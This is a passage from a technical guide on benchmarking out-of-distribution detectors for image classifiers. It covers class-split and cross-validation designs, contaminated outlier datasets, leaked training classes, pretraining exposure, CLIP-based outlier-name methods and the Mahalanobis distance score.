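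Splitting one dataset also has drawbacks. With four classes of CIFAR-10 withheld, the classifier learns from 30,000 training pictures instead of 50,000 and has only six classes to choose from. Zhang and colleagues criticise such splits for reducing the scale and complexity of the problem and making the benchmark less representative of real use. They concede that the practice is "well-suited for studying near-OOD detection", since the known and unknown pictures differ very little except in class. A six-class test can show whether a method reacts to new objects at all, but its AUROC is a poor predictor of how well the method will work on a classifier with a thousand classes.

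The withheld classes may also be ones the developer needs. A driving system has to recognise trucks, for example, so a version trained without them is useful only for the test. Removing trucks also makes the rest of the task easier, because the classifier no longer has to tell them from automobiles. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, classifiers trained on six CIFAR-10 classes were 97.1% accurate on average, compared with 95.5% for those trained on all ten.

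The developer therefore tests the detector on a different model from the one that will be deployed, and cannot easily correct for the difference. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones across the standard splits, which suggests that detection would also be weaker on the harder ten-class task. But Ahmed and Courville found no such link when they compared results for different withheld classes. Withholding cats gave the most accurate of the ten classifiers but only a middling detection score.

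Finally, the result depends on which classes the developer withholds. Ahmed and Courville trained ten sets of classifiers on CIFAR-10, leaving a different class out of each set, and used MSP as the score. Average precision was 49% with deer as the unknown class and 14% with automobiles, and the mean over all ten classes was 35%. Automobiles were probably harder to detect because trucks remained among the known classes. Ahmed and Courville also withheld single members of narrow groups from ImageNet, such as one of ten kinds of car. Average precision for ambulances was 11%, barely above the 10% that guessing would give.

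CIFAR-10 allows 210 different choices of four unknown classes, and some are much easier than others. *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution Classes* (Sun and Wang, 2022) splits the dataset by meaning, with the six animals as ID data and the four vehicles as outliers. No unknown class is then closely related to a known one, whereas a random split can easily separate automobiles from trucks. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of classes affected performance much more than the test's "openness" did. Open-set researchers have long used openness to describe a test's difficulty, but it depends only on the numbers of classes, so it is the same for all 210 choices.

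### New classes from the same source

A developer can sometimes avoid both sets of drawbacks by finding additional classes in the collection that the ID data came from. Zhang and colleagues do this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which share a source and differ little in picture style. A classifier can train on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and then be tested on CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

Vaze and colleagues built the equivalent for ImageNet. They used all 1,000 classes of the standard version as ID data and drew the unknown classes from a larger version with about 11,000. They chose an easy and a hard set of 1,000 classes each, based on how close the new classes were in meaning to the known ones. Because both sets have the same number of classes, any gap in results between them comes from the choice of classes. The researchers also recommend datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft types,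 where experts have already settled what counts as a separate class.

This option needs a larger labelled collection from the same source. Companies with their own data often lack one, but it is still worth looking for. The hospital with the finger X-ray classifier can use elbow and shoulder X-rays from the same machines, so it doesn't need to withhold anything the classifier should learn.

### Why ordinary cross-validation fails

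When a developer splits one dataset only once, the result depends on which data happen to be held out. The usual remedy in machine learning is cross-validation. The developer divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, trains on all but one, and tests on the one left out. The developer repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the k results.

This procedure does not work when applied directly to a mixture of known and unknown classes, because ordinary folds each receive some pictures of every class. If apples are an unknown class and there are five folds, each round puts four fifths of the apple pictures into the training folds and tests on the remaining fifth. No picture is in both sets, but a detector that uses outlier exposure still trains on the same unknown class it is tested on.

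A detector that never uses outliers before the test avoids this problem, because it ignores the apples in the training folds. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, accept ordinary folds in that case. They prefer folds made of whole classes when a comparison also includes detectors that do use outliers, so that all the detectors are tested the same way. Folds made of whole classes also make sense for a detector that uses the outliers in the training folds only to tune its constants.

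### DCV-ROOD step by step

DCV-ROOD stands for Dual Cross-Validation for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection. It is "dual" because it divides the ID data and the outliers by different rules:

1. The developer decides which classes are known and which are unknown. With two separate datasets, this step is already done.
2. The pictures of each known class go into k folds in equal shares, so that every fold has the same mix of known classes. This is known as stratified sampling.
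3. The unknown classes go into k folds as whole classes, so that all the apples are in one fold.
4. Each fold of known pictures joins one fold of unknown classes.
5. In each round, the classifier trains on the known pictures in k − 1 of the joint folds. A detector with outlier exposure also trains on the unknown classes in those folds, and other detectors ignore them.
6. The remaining fold supplies both the ID pictures and the outliers for the test. After k rounds, the developer averages the results.

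Each unknown class serves once as a test outlier and k − 1 times as possible exposure data. In each round, the exposure and test outliers come from different classes, but they share a source if all the unknown classes come from one dataset.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues have a second version for the many label sets that have a hierarchy. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize cocker spaniels and labradors. Birds are easy for it to flag as unknown, but huskies are much harder. If a random split puts only birds in the unknown group, or in one of its folds, the classifier's measured performance will be too high.

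In the second version, the developer first chooses the classification level, the level of the hierarchy at which the classifier gives its answers. The groups one level higher serve as strata. The developer randomly selects the same proportion of classes from each stratum to be unknown, so each group contributes both known and unknown classes. The developer then spreads each stratum's unknown classes over the folds, again keeping every class whole, and merges the results. For the known pictures, the developer divides each class at the lowest level of the hierarchy equally among the folds, even if the classifier never has to name that level.

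### A worked example on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each, with 600 pictures per class. The fruit and vegetables superclass contains apples, mushrooms, oranges, pears and sweet peppers. If the classifier has to predict the class rather than the superclass, the split is stratified by superclass. Making two classes in each superclass unknown leaves 60 known classes and 40 unknown ones. For example, apples and pears could be the two unknown classes in the fruit and vegetables superclass.

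Each class has to stay whole, so if every superclass must appear in every fold, only two folds are possible, one with the apples and one with the pears. The first round uses the apples and 19 other unknown classes for exposure, and the pears and 19 others for testing. The second round swaps the two folds.

The limit follows from the number of unknown classes per superclass, and raising it costs known classes:

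| Unknown classes per superclass | Known classes | Unknown classes | Most folds possible | Exposure classes per round | Test classes per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 60 | 20 |

An illustration by Urrea-Castaño and colleagues does not account for this limit. It uses four folds and makes 40% of the five subclasses in each class unknown, but those two unknown subclasses can appear in at most two folds.

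Using two folds also leaves less ID data for training, because DCV-ROOD uses the same number of folds for the known classes as for the unknown ones. The classifier therefore trains on half of the known-class pictures, or 300 per class. A developer could use five folds for the known classes and two for the unknown ones, but that departs from the published procedure.

The flat version of DCV-ROOD ignores the superclasses and splits the 40 unknown classes into five folds of eight. Each round uses 32 of these classes for exposure and eight for testing, and the classifier trains on 480 pictures of each known class. However, a test fold covers at most eight of the 20 superclasses. A round whose eight classes happen to be easy will give a high score, although the average over five rounds still includes all 40.

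The two designs also differ in how much they help outlier exposure. With two folds, every test class has a relative in the exposure set, since the detector always trains on apples before it is tested on pears, or the reverse. With five flat folds, apples and pears have an 18% chance (7 in 39) of landing in the same fold, in which case the detector is tested on both without having trained on either. In use, a new class may have no relative in the exposure set, and the two-fold design cannot test that case. A developer who wants to test it should withhold entire superclasses, such as all five kinds of fruit and vegetables, and leave them out of the exposure set as well.

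### False outliers

Stratifying at the lowest level of the hierarchy prevents an error that Urrea-Castaño and colleagues call a false OOD, or false outlier. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats, and its training folds contain cocker spaniels and labradors but no shih tzus. The detector may then flag a shih tzu during testing. This counts as a false alarm because a shih tzu is a dog, but the cause is the gap in the training folds. The opposite mistake is to label a class as unknown in the test when the classifier has trained on it, which penalizes the detector for accepting familiar images.

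Whether a picture is a false outlier depends on the label set. In the CIFAR-100 example, the classifier predicts the class, so apples are a proper unknown class. If it predicted only the superclass, apples would be a subtype of fruit and vegetables, and withholding them would produce false outliers. The same applies in medicine, where one disease can have several subtypes.

The remedy requires subtype labels, which a dataset may not have. It also measures the false-alarm rate only on subtypes that the classifier has seen, because every known subtype appears in every training fold. In use, the system will encounter breeds that are missing from the training set, and it will probably flag some of them. A developer can estimate how many by withholding one breed from training and counting it as ID in the test.

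### How well DCV-ROOD works

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested the procedure on eleven combinations of ID data and outliers. Ten pair two whole datasets, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data and the other CIFAR set, Tiny ImageNet, textures, handwritten digits or handwritten letters as the outliers. The eleventh splits CIFAR-100 by superclass and is the only one to use the hierarchical version. They compared eight detection scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour distance, before and after outlier exposure.

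For reference, they repeated each experiment on 100 random splits and averaged the results. They then ran DCV-ROOD ten times and checked whether each run led to the same conclusions about which detectors differ. Eight detectors make 28 pairs. In 21 of those pairs, the reference experiments showed a significant difference in the share of outliers caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. DCV-ROOD found the difference in all ten runs for 20 of these pairs and in seven runs for the remaining one, an average of 9.86 runs out of ten. For the other seven pairs, it reported a significant difference in an average of one run out of ten.

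Agreement scores for AUROC and the other measures ranged from 8.0 to 9.3. Unsupported differences occurred in 0.5 to 2.1 runs out of ten, depending on the measure and significance level.

These figures are good but support only a limited claim. Seven of the 21 pairs involve one detector that was much weaker than the rest, and almost any procedure would have found those differences. The reference experiments used the same datasets as DCV-ROOD, so the agreement shows that a few careful splits can replace 100 random ones, but not that either predicts how a detector will do on outliers from other datasets. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues did not compare their method with ten ordinary random splits by class, so it is unclear how much the careful division into folds contributes. Their network was also pretrained on ImageNet, which includes Tiny ImageNet, so some of the "unknown" classes were not new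 to it.

Their tables contain a second result that matters more for the dispute over known outliers. In every combination, the exposure and test outliers came from the same dataset but shared no classes. That dataset had the same origin as the ID data in only some combinations. The energy score combines all the logits into one number, and the table shows its average AUROC over the 100 reference splits.

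| ID data and outliers | Same origin? | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, split by superclass | Yes | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Yes | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Yes | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | No | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and letters | No | 94.8% | 99.95% |
| CIFAR-100 and letters | No | 67.7% | 97.1% |

Outlier exposure made a large difference only when the known and unknown images came from different datasets. On the superclass split, none of the eight scores changed by more than about 1.5 points. This is probably because the network learned to recognise the outliers' dataset, as Lee and Kang also found for fitted scores. Difference in meaning does not explain the pattern, since detection still improved by 15 points on Tiny ImageNet, whose object photographs are much like those in CIFAR-100.

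Wang and colleagues report a similar but milder contrast. In their tests, outlier exposure brought scores close to the maximum on benchmarks made of separate datasets and often helped on class splits, though less. The DCV-ROOD experiments trained with outlier exposure for only five passes over the data, so longer training or a more varied exposure set might have improved results on the splits. Still, a test of whether exposure carries over to new kinds of object should use outliers from the same source as the ID data.

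### Which construction to choose, and what to release

Separate datasets are the right choice when the developer cannot retrain the classifier, or when the outliers expected in use come from a different source than the training data. For example, a web service that asks for photographs of plants will also receive screenshots and scanned documents, and it is fine for a detector to catch these by their format. If the developer trains or tunes the detector on outliers, the test outliers should come from datasets used for neither.

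A class split is better when the new classes will come from the same source as the known ones. Ahmed and Courville give the example of wildlife cameras that should alert their keepers to an invasive species. The camera and the background stay the same, and only the animal is new. If the collection includes classes that the classifier does not need, the developer should use those as the unknowns and keep all the known classes in training. Otherwise, withholding one class or a few at a time keeps the test model closer to the final one than a six-to-four split does, but requires more training runs. Many systems will meet both new classes and new formats, so it is sensible to run both tests and report the results separately, because good results on new formats would raise an average and hide failures on new classes.

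If the product should recognise the classes withheld in a class split, they belong back in the training data before release. A classifier released without training on trucks, for example, will either flag every truck as unknown or call it an automobile. Returning the withheld classes does not break the strict rule, because they are ID classes of the finished system. A developer who follows that rule can also use class splits to compare methods before release, since all the pictures come from the ID data.

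Retraining produces a new model, though, which the split has not tested. The new model's task is also different, because it has more classes to confuse and different unknown classes will be difficult to detect. In ordinary cross-validation, the final model does the same task as the test models with somewhat more data. The AUROC from the split is evidence about the method, but only a rough guide to how well the released detector will perform. The developer has to reset the threshold using the new model's scores, and should keep some other outliers, from the same source if possible, for a final test of that model.

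Under the strict rule, classes that the product does not need to recognise stay out of training and can serve as the last test. A developer who uses outlier exposure may prefer to add all of them to the final exposure set, which would grow from 20 or 32 classes to 40 in the CIFAR-100 example. That may improve the detector, but it will then have trained on the test outliers, so a direct test of the released model needs unknown classes from outside the split.

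## Checking that the unknown classes are unknown to the model

A model can have learned to recognize a class that is missing from its label set. The pictures chosen as outliers may show known objects, the developer may have left a supposedly unknown class in the training data, or the network may have learned the class during pretraining. Some of these faults make a detector look worse than it is, others make it look better, and a check that catches one can miss the rest.

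### Known objects among the test outliers

The usual ImageNet classifier knows 1,000 classes, so it is hard to find photographs that contain none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count a picture as OOD only if it shows no object from any of those classes, even in the background. They drew 400 random pictures from each of eleven popular outlier datasets and looked for ID objects in every one, leaving unclear cases out of the count. Results for eight of the datasets were:

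| Outlier dataset | Pictures with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenery) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy set | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard set | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Vaze and colleagues drew the two SSB sets from the larger version of ImageNet, so taking new classes from the same source does not prevent the problem.

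Sometimes the outlier class is a known class or part of one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases the class is new but a known object appears in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife, or a zebra in the texture class "striped". Comparing class names catches some overlaps of the first kind but none of the second. Five of the eleven datasets come from ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, and between 20% and 53% of their pictures still contained known objects. One reason is that the dictionary behind ImageNet lists "police dog" separately from the breeds, although most pictures in that class show German shepherds, which are a known class.

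The effect on results is clearest in the miss rate, the share of outliers that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID data (FPR95 with ID data as the positive class). A perfect detector would accept about 95% of the Places pictures that contain ID objects, so its miss rate would be roughly 57%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, a strong recent network, and the best one had a miss rate of 25.3% on Places. It must have flagged more than half of the pictures with ID objects as outliers, and the benchmark counts those as successes. This may not matter to a developer whose classifier only has to name the main object, but that developer is using a looser definition of OOD than Bitterwolf and colleagues do.

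Contamination also penalises better classifiers. In one test picture, a vision transformer (ViT) confidently recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, and the benchmark counted this as an error. It counted the weaker ResNet-50's wrong, low-confidence guess of "squirrel monkey" as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures with ID objects from their Species sample, a ViT's miss rate fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

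Cleaning the sample can even reverse the ranking of two scores. With another transformer, XCiT, MSP missed 79.8% of the Species sample and a nearest-neighbour score missed 82.5%. On the cleaned sample, MSP missed 69.2% and the nearest-neighbour score missed 65.7%. The cleaned sample has only 172 pictures, so this is weak evidence about which score is better, but a paper that used the original dataset would have ranked MSP first.

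### Checking pictures by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a clean and difficult outlier set for ImageNet without looking at the pictures, because a program that could filter them reliably would already solve the detection problem. Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, then inspected every picture themselves, with a ViT's top five predictions on screen to remind them what to look for. They removed a picture if an ID object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They also released the 2,715 clean pictures from their survey of the eleven older datasets.

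They left out borderline classes, since a detector could reasonably treat them as known. For example, ImageNet's orangutan class has both the general word "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species as keywords, so a Sumatran orangutan fits one keyword but not the other.

Conversely, some pictures that ImageNet labels as ID show something outside its 1,000 classes, and Rozumnyi and colleagues turned these into a test set. They started with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two annotators judged each picture separately, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar ID classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 pictures as OOD, found an ID object in 962, and could not settle the other 980. Of the 474 pictures that the earlier project had explicitly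 marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, 197 contained an ID object, so a single round of human labelling is not enough for difficult pictures.

With EVA02-L and the best of the 21 scores for each dataset, the miss rate was 16.9% on NINCO, 12.2% on the cleaned older pictures and 65.0% on the new set. Choosing the score by its test result biases all three rates downward. The new set is small, but its sampling error is under four points, far too little to explain the gap. The people who first labelled ImageNet had already got the pictures in the new set wrong, so it is a better test of lookalikes than of the average unknown input.

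A developer can apply the same check to any test set. A random sample of 400 pictures is enough to estimate the share that contain ID objects to within about five percentage points. If that share is more than a few percent, every picture needs inspection. The person checking should not see the detector's scores. Inspecting only the outliers that the detector accepted makes it look better than it is, because this removes pictures with ID objects that were wrongly counted as errors but keeps those that were wrongly counted as successes.

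### A trained class in the role of the unknown

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran describes a document benchmark that used memos as the unknown class even though the classifier had trained on them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326. It records how switching off parts of the classifier changes the classifier's internal representation of a page, then compares that record with those of the ID training documents. Because those documents included memos, the detector had learned memos as ID data.

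A familiar class should on its own give an AUROC near 0.5, because its OOD scores should be similar to those of other known classes. The AUROC falls below 0.5 when the class lies closer to the centre of the ID data than the average ID test example does. The detector then gives the "outliers" lower OOD scores than the documents it should accept, and this correct ranking counts as an error in the test.

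Retraining without memos raised the detector's AUROC to 0.911. It also raised the AUROC of a plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.555 to 0.937 and that of a nearest-neighbour distance from 0.634 to 0.924. As a quicker check, Balachandran kept the original model and replaced the memos with advertisements, a class the model had never trained on, and the first detector's AUROC rose to 0.936. In all, the study retrained 20 document models and 15 text models with one class left out, and the extreme inversion did not recur.

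### A test for trained classes

A result below chance is an obvious warning, but a leaked class can also give an AUROC of 0.6 and pass for a difficult one. Balachandran proposes a test that tells the two apart without retraining the network. It uses two measurements on the network's internal features:

- A simple linear classifier learns to separate the ID data from the supposed outliers, with labels for both. Its AUROC on held-out examples must be at least 0.95.
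- A Mahalanobis detector and a nearest-neighbour detector, each fitted on ID data alone, try to find the same outliers. The better of their two AUROCs must be below 0.65.

If a linear classifier separates the unknown class easily but the detectors accept it as ID, the class has probably leaked into the training data, because a network learns to separate the classes it trains on. A new class that is hard to detect is often hard to separate too. In one text experiment, the unknown class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware. The better detector reached only 0.57 and the linear classifier reached 0.91, so the test correctly raised no alarm.

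Balachandran tried the test on 52 cases with known answers, using two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It detected 18 of 20 leaked classes and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cat class, which lies towards the edge of the ID features, so the detectors gave cats fairly high OOD scores even after being fitted on them. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a pair with no leak but very similar contents. The 52 cases use only four trained networks, so these rates may not hold for other models.

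On 24 standard pairs of ID and outlier datasets, the test raised one alarm, for the same CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair. Combining two separate datasets therefore does not seem to cause this kind of leak. The test raised no alarm when STL-10 supplied the outliers for CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. Most of those outliers are ID by the label set, the fault that Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for by eye. The detectors still reach an AUROC of about 0.8 because the STL-10 images come from another source and look different enough. The absence of an alarm therefore does not rule out shared classes or known objects in the background.

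The test is also unreliable on some kinds of features. On the classifier's ordinary features, the original memo leak triggered it in only two of five training runs, because the better detector's AUROC averaged 0.64, just under the limit. A developer who still has the training labels should compare them with the list of unknown classes instead. The test is more useful for checking someone else's benchmark, where the documentation may be incomplete.

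If the test flags a class, the developer can refit the detector without that class and leave the network unchanged. For CIFAR-10 automobiles and a ResNet-50, this raised the better AUROC from 0.251 to 0.990. All 20 leaked classes in the experiment scored at least 0.81 after the same change. But the network had trained on automobiles, so 0.990 doesn't measure how well the detector would find a class the network had never seen. Measuring that requires retraining the network without the class.

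### When classes overlap without a leak

In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) found below-chance results in class splits where nothing had leaked. They withheld each class of a dataset in turn and fitted simple detectors on the rest, using either raw pixels or the features of an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress and rebuild pictures. A detector's AUROC on the withheld class falls below 0.5 if that class resembles typical ID pictures more than some ID pictures do.

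Their class-leakage index measures how thoroughly the classes mix. For each picture i, it takes the k most similar pictures and finds the share that have a different label, then averages over all m pictures:

L = (1/m) Σᵢ (number of i's k neighbours with a different label) / k

The index L is 0 if every picture's neighbours belong to its own class, and about 0.9 if ten equally large classes are mixed at random. The table gives L and the share of results below chance, averaged over three detectors.

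| Dataset and features | Index | AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette, autoencoder | 0.84 | 50% |

Reversing the score would not help, because it would improve results for the classes below 0.5 but worsen them for the others, and a developer cannot know which kind will appear in use. Ascárate and colleagues therefore want papers to report the index alongside any class-split result. Their evidence comes from features that were not trained to separate the classes. A good classifier's features keep classes much further apart, so the finding does not invalidate class splits that test a trained classifier.

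Despite its name, the index does not detect leaked training classes. Balachandran computed a version of it on the same 52 cases, and it separated leaked from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.995 for a score based on the two-part test. The average index was 0.087 for leaked cases and 0.094 for clean ones. A class that the network trained on forms a tight cluster, so its pictures have neighbours with the same label and the index stays low. The detector still accepts the cluster because it was part of the ID data used in the fit. The index is meant for a class that really was withheld and is scattered among the known ones, which these cases were not designed to test.

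### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

Developers can compare label lists only if they can inspect the training data, and the makers of pretrained networks often do not release theirs. Several studies reviewed in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that pretraining improves OOD detection. The improvement might come from better features, or from pretraining data that included the unknown classes.

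In a rare direct comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues divided NINCO's classes by whether ImageNet-21K also contains them, and tested networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. If exposure to the unknown classes explained the improvement from pretraining, pretraining should help more on the classes that ImageNet-21K contains. The table shows by how many points pretraining lowered the average miss rate, so higher is better.

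| Network | MSP, class not in 21K | MSP, class in 21K | Mahalanobis, class not in 21K | Mahalanobis, class in 21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3-B | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |

With MSP, pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes for all four networks. With the Mahalanobis distance, which gave lower miss rates in most cases, this pattern held only for ViT-B and reversed for the other three. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference overall, and they warn that the groups differ in difficulty and size, with nine classes in one and 55 in the other. A single class can shift the smaller group's average by up to 11 points. Exposure may well matter for some scores, but it cannot fully explain the gains, because most of the networks also improved clearly on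 classes outside ImageNet-21K.

A network can also learn to recognize an unknown class without the detector using that ability. The best detector on NINCO, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and combined with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions. Yet a ViT classifier with ImageNet-21K's own labels classified 92% of the same pictures as fur seals.

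More pretraining data does not guarantee better detection. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had a best miss rate of 80.2%, compared with 87.0% for the smallest CLIP model. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without labels from very large picture collections, did better, at 68.7% and 64.4%. But they are also far bigger than the ResNet-50, so their advantage may not come from having seen the unknown classes.

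### Outlier classes named in text

Unknown classes can also enter training through models like CLIP. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and it learned to give a picture and its caption similar lists. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with the name of every known class. The simplest detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies a softmax to these similarities and flags the picture if the highest probability is low. It needs no training pictures for the task and no outliers.

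NegLabel, a method from 2024, adds thousands of outlier names taken from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. If A is the summed similarity to the known names and N the summed similarity to the outlier names, both after an exponential, the detector flags pictures for which

A / (A + N)

is low. Suppose CLIP compares an apple with the ten CIFAR-10 names and finds a similarity of 0.22 to "automobile" and 0.18 to each of the others. After the usual division by 0.01 and the softmax, "automobile" gets a probability of 86%, so MCM would probably accept the apple. If the outlier list includes "apple", with a similarity of 0.30, the ratio drops to about 0.0004 and NegLabel flags the picture.

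According to *OODD* (2025), with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, the added names cut the miss rate from 30.9% to 1.9% on iNaturalist plants, but only from 57.8% to 43.6% on Textures. The many plant names in WordNet may explain part of the difference.

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much the choice of names matters. They averaged the miss rates of eight models of the CLIP type on their 655 pictures and changed only the list of outlier names:

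| Outlier names | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 names from WordNet | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 lookalikes of the known classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The 522 true names of the test classes | 13.8% |

The detector in the last row is not usable in practice, because it requires knowing every unknown class in advance. Its result shows that the models can recognise most of these objects once they are given the right word, and how much a developer could gain, perhaps unintentionally, by writing the list after looking at the test set. A strict rule that covers only pictures would not catch this, because no outlier picture would enter the training data.

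Geng and colleagues would call an apple an unknown known if the developer knows it only by name. If the names come from a general dictionary or from the ID class names alone, a good result still shows that the detector can handle classes nobody picked for the test. If they come from the test labels, the result applies only to unknown classes that the developer can list.

Outlier names can also cause false alarms. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that a list mined from WordNet may include "blue-eyed African daisy" when "daisy" is a known class. CLIP tends to score the more specific name higher, so the detector flags daisies as unknown.

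Some methods keep adding names during the test. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) looks up new words for test pictures that it classifies as outliers with high confidence. Its score, like those of other detectors that learn during use, therefore measures a detector that has already learned from some of the test outliers.

### Unseen by the network or unseen by the task

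Read literally, the strict rule forbids pretraining on unknown classes, because the network's weights then depend on OOD examples, no matter who did the training. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* similarly warns that such leakage can inflate results, which then don't hold up in real use. It recommends that benchmarks replace everyday objects with specialised material such as pathology slides and satellite images.

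The opposing position is that the task determines what counts as "unseen". Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, use a pretrained image generator only as a source of features, and count anything that differs from the detector's ID reference data as OOD. In some of their tests, the ID data are house numbers and the outliers are CIFAR-10 pictures, even though the generator was trained on CIFAR-10. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, likewise treat an object as unknown if its name is missing from the list the model has to choose from. They found that models trained on web-scale data often misclassify such objects, and that simply making the list longer made performance worse.

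The task-based definition is better for deciding which inputs a detector should flag. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct answer for an apple, whatever its network was pretrained on. Many unknown objects that a deployed system encounters will also be common, so any help from pretraining is a real benefit to its users.

But a good result on classes that meet the definition may not predict how well the detector handles classes the network has never seen. A hospital, for example, may want to know whether its detector would flag a disease that nobody had described when the network was trained. Success on apples and fur seals is weak evidence for that if the network had seen thousands of both. A developer can reasonably use the pretrained network and report that the test classes were new to the task, but needs separate evidence to claim that they were new to the network.

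### Checks when the pretraining data are closed

The developer chooses the list of outlier names, so it can be inspected even if the pretraining data cannot. The list should be searched for the names of the test classes, their synonyms, and subtypes of the known classes. Fixing the list before choosing the test set also helps.

If a model accepts text, the developer can give it the true names of the test classes and check whether it sorts the pictures correctly. If it does, its pretraining data very probably included those classes. Failure is weaker evidence that the classes are unknown, since the pretraining data may have included the objects under other names or without captions. For a network without text input, training a linear classifier on the test classes can't replace this check. In Balachandran's experiments, such classifiers separated every outlier dataset, including textures and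 house numbers, from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 0.94, so good separation is little evidence of earlier exposure.

The developer can also repeat the test with a second network whose pretraining data are public. They can then sort the unknown classes by whether they appear in those data, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, or pretrain a smaller network with the unknown classes removed. Rouzoumka and colleagues ran their benchmark with generators trained on CIFAR-10 and then with generators trained on photographs of faces. If the ranking of the detectors stays the same after such a change, it probably does not depend on the data one network was trained on. The absolute scores may still differ because one network is better than the other.

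The most direct evidence that a class is unknown to the model is that it did not exist when pretraining ended, as with a newly released product. New photographs of apples are not enough, because the pretraining data may include other photographs of apples. However, few fields produce enough new classes for a large test, and a new product may look much like an old one.

Specialised pictures are easier to find, and a web-trained network has probably seen fewer of them. But the ID data are then unfamiliar too, which makes the results harder to interpret. *COOkeD* (2025) found that CLIP without further training was very poor at detecting near-OOD textures, and that a small ResNet-18 trained on texture pictures did much better. A low score for CLIP on pathology slides could therefore mean that its results on everyday objects depended on having seen such objects in training, or only that it cannot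 tell the known kinds of tissue apart. Measuring its accuracy on the known classes helps to distinguish these explanations.

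## Building a detector from in-distribution data alone

Under the strict rule, a developer has only a trained classifier, its labelled training data and some ID examples kept out of training. The developer must use these to choose a score, set any constants in it, and pick a threshold. Most of the scores below use the network's features, the few hundred to two thousand numbers that its last layer turns into logits.

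### Distance to the known classes

Pictures of a known class tend to form a cluster in feature space, so a picture far from every cluster is suspicious. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, based the Mahalanobis score on this idea. Let f(x) be the features of input x. For each class c, the developer averages the features of its N_c training examples:

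μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the examples of class c

A single covariance matrix V, computed from all N training examples, describes how the features spread around their class means:

V = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the class of xᵢ

The squared distance from x to class c, and the OOD score, are then

d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

S(x) = min_c d_c(x)

The inverse matrix gives more weight to directions in which known examples vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A shift of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

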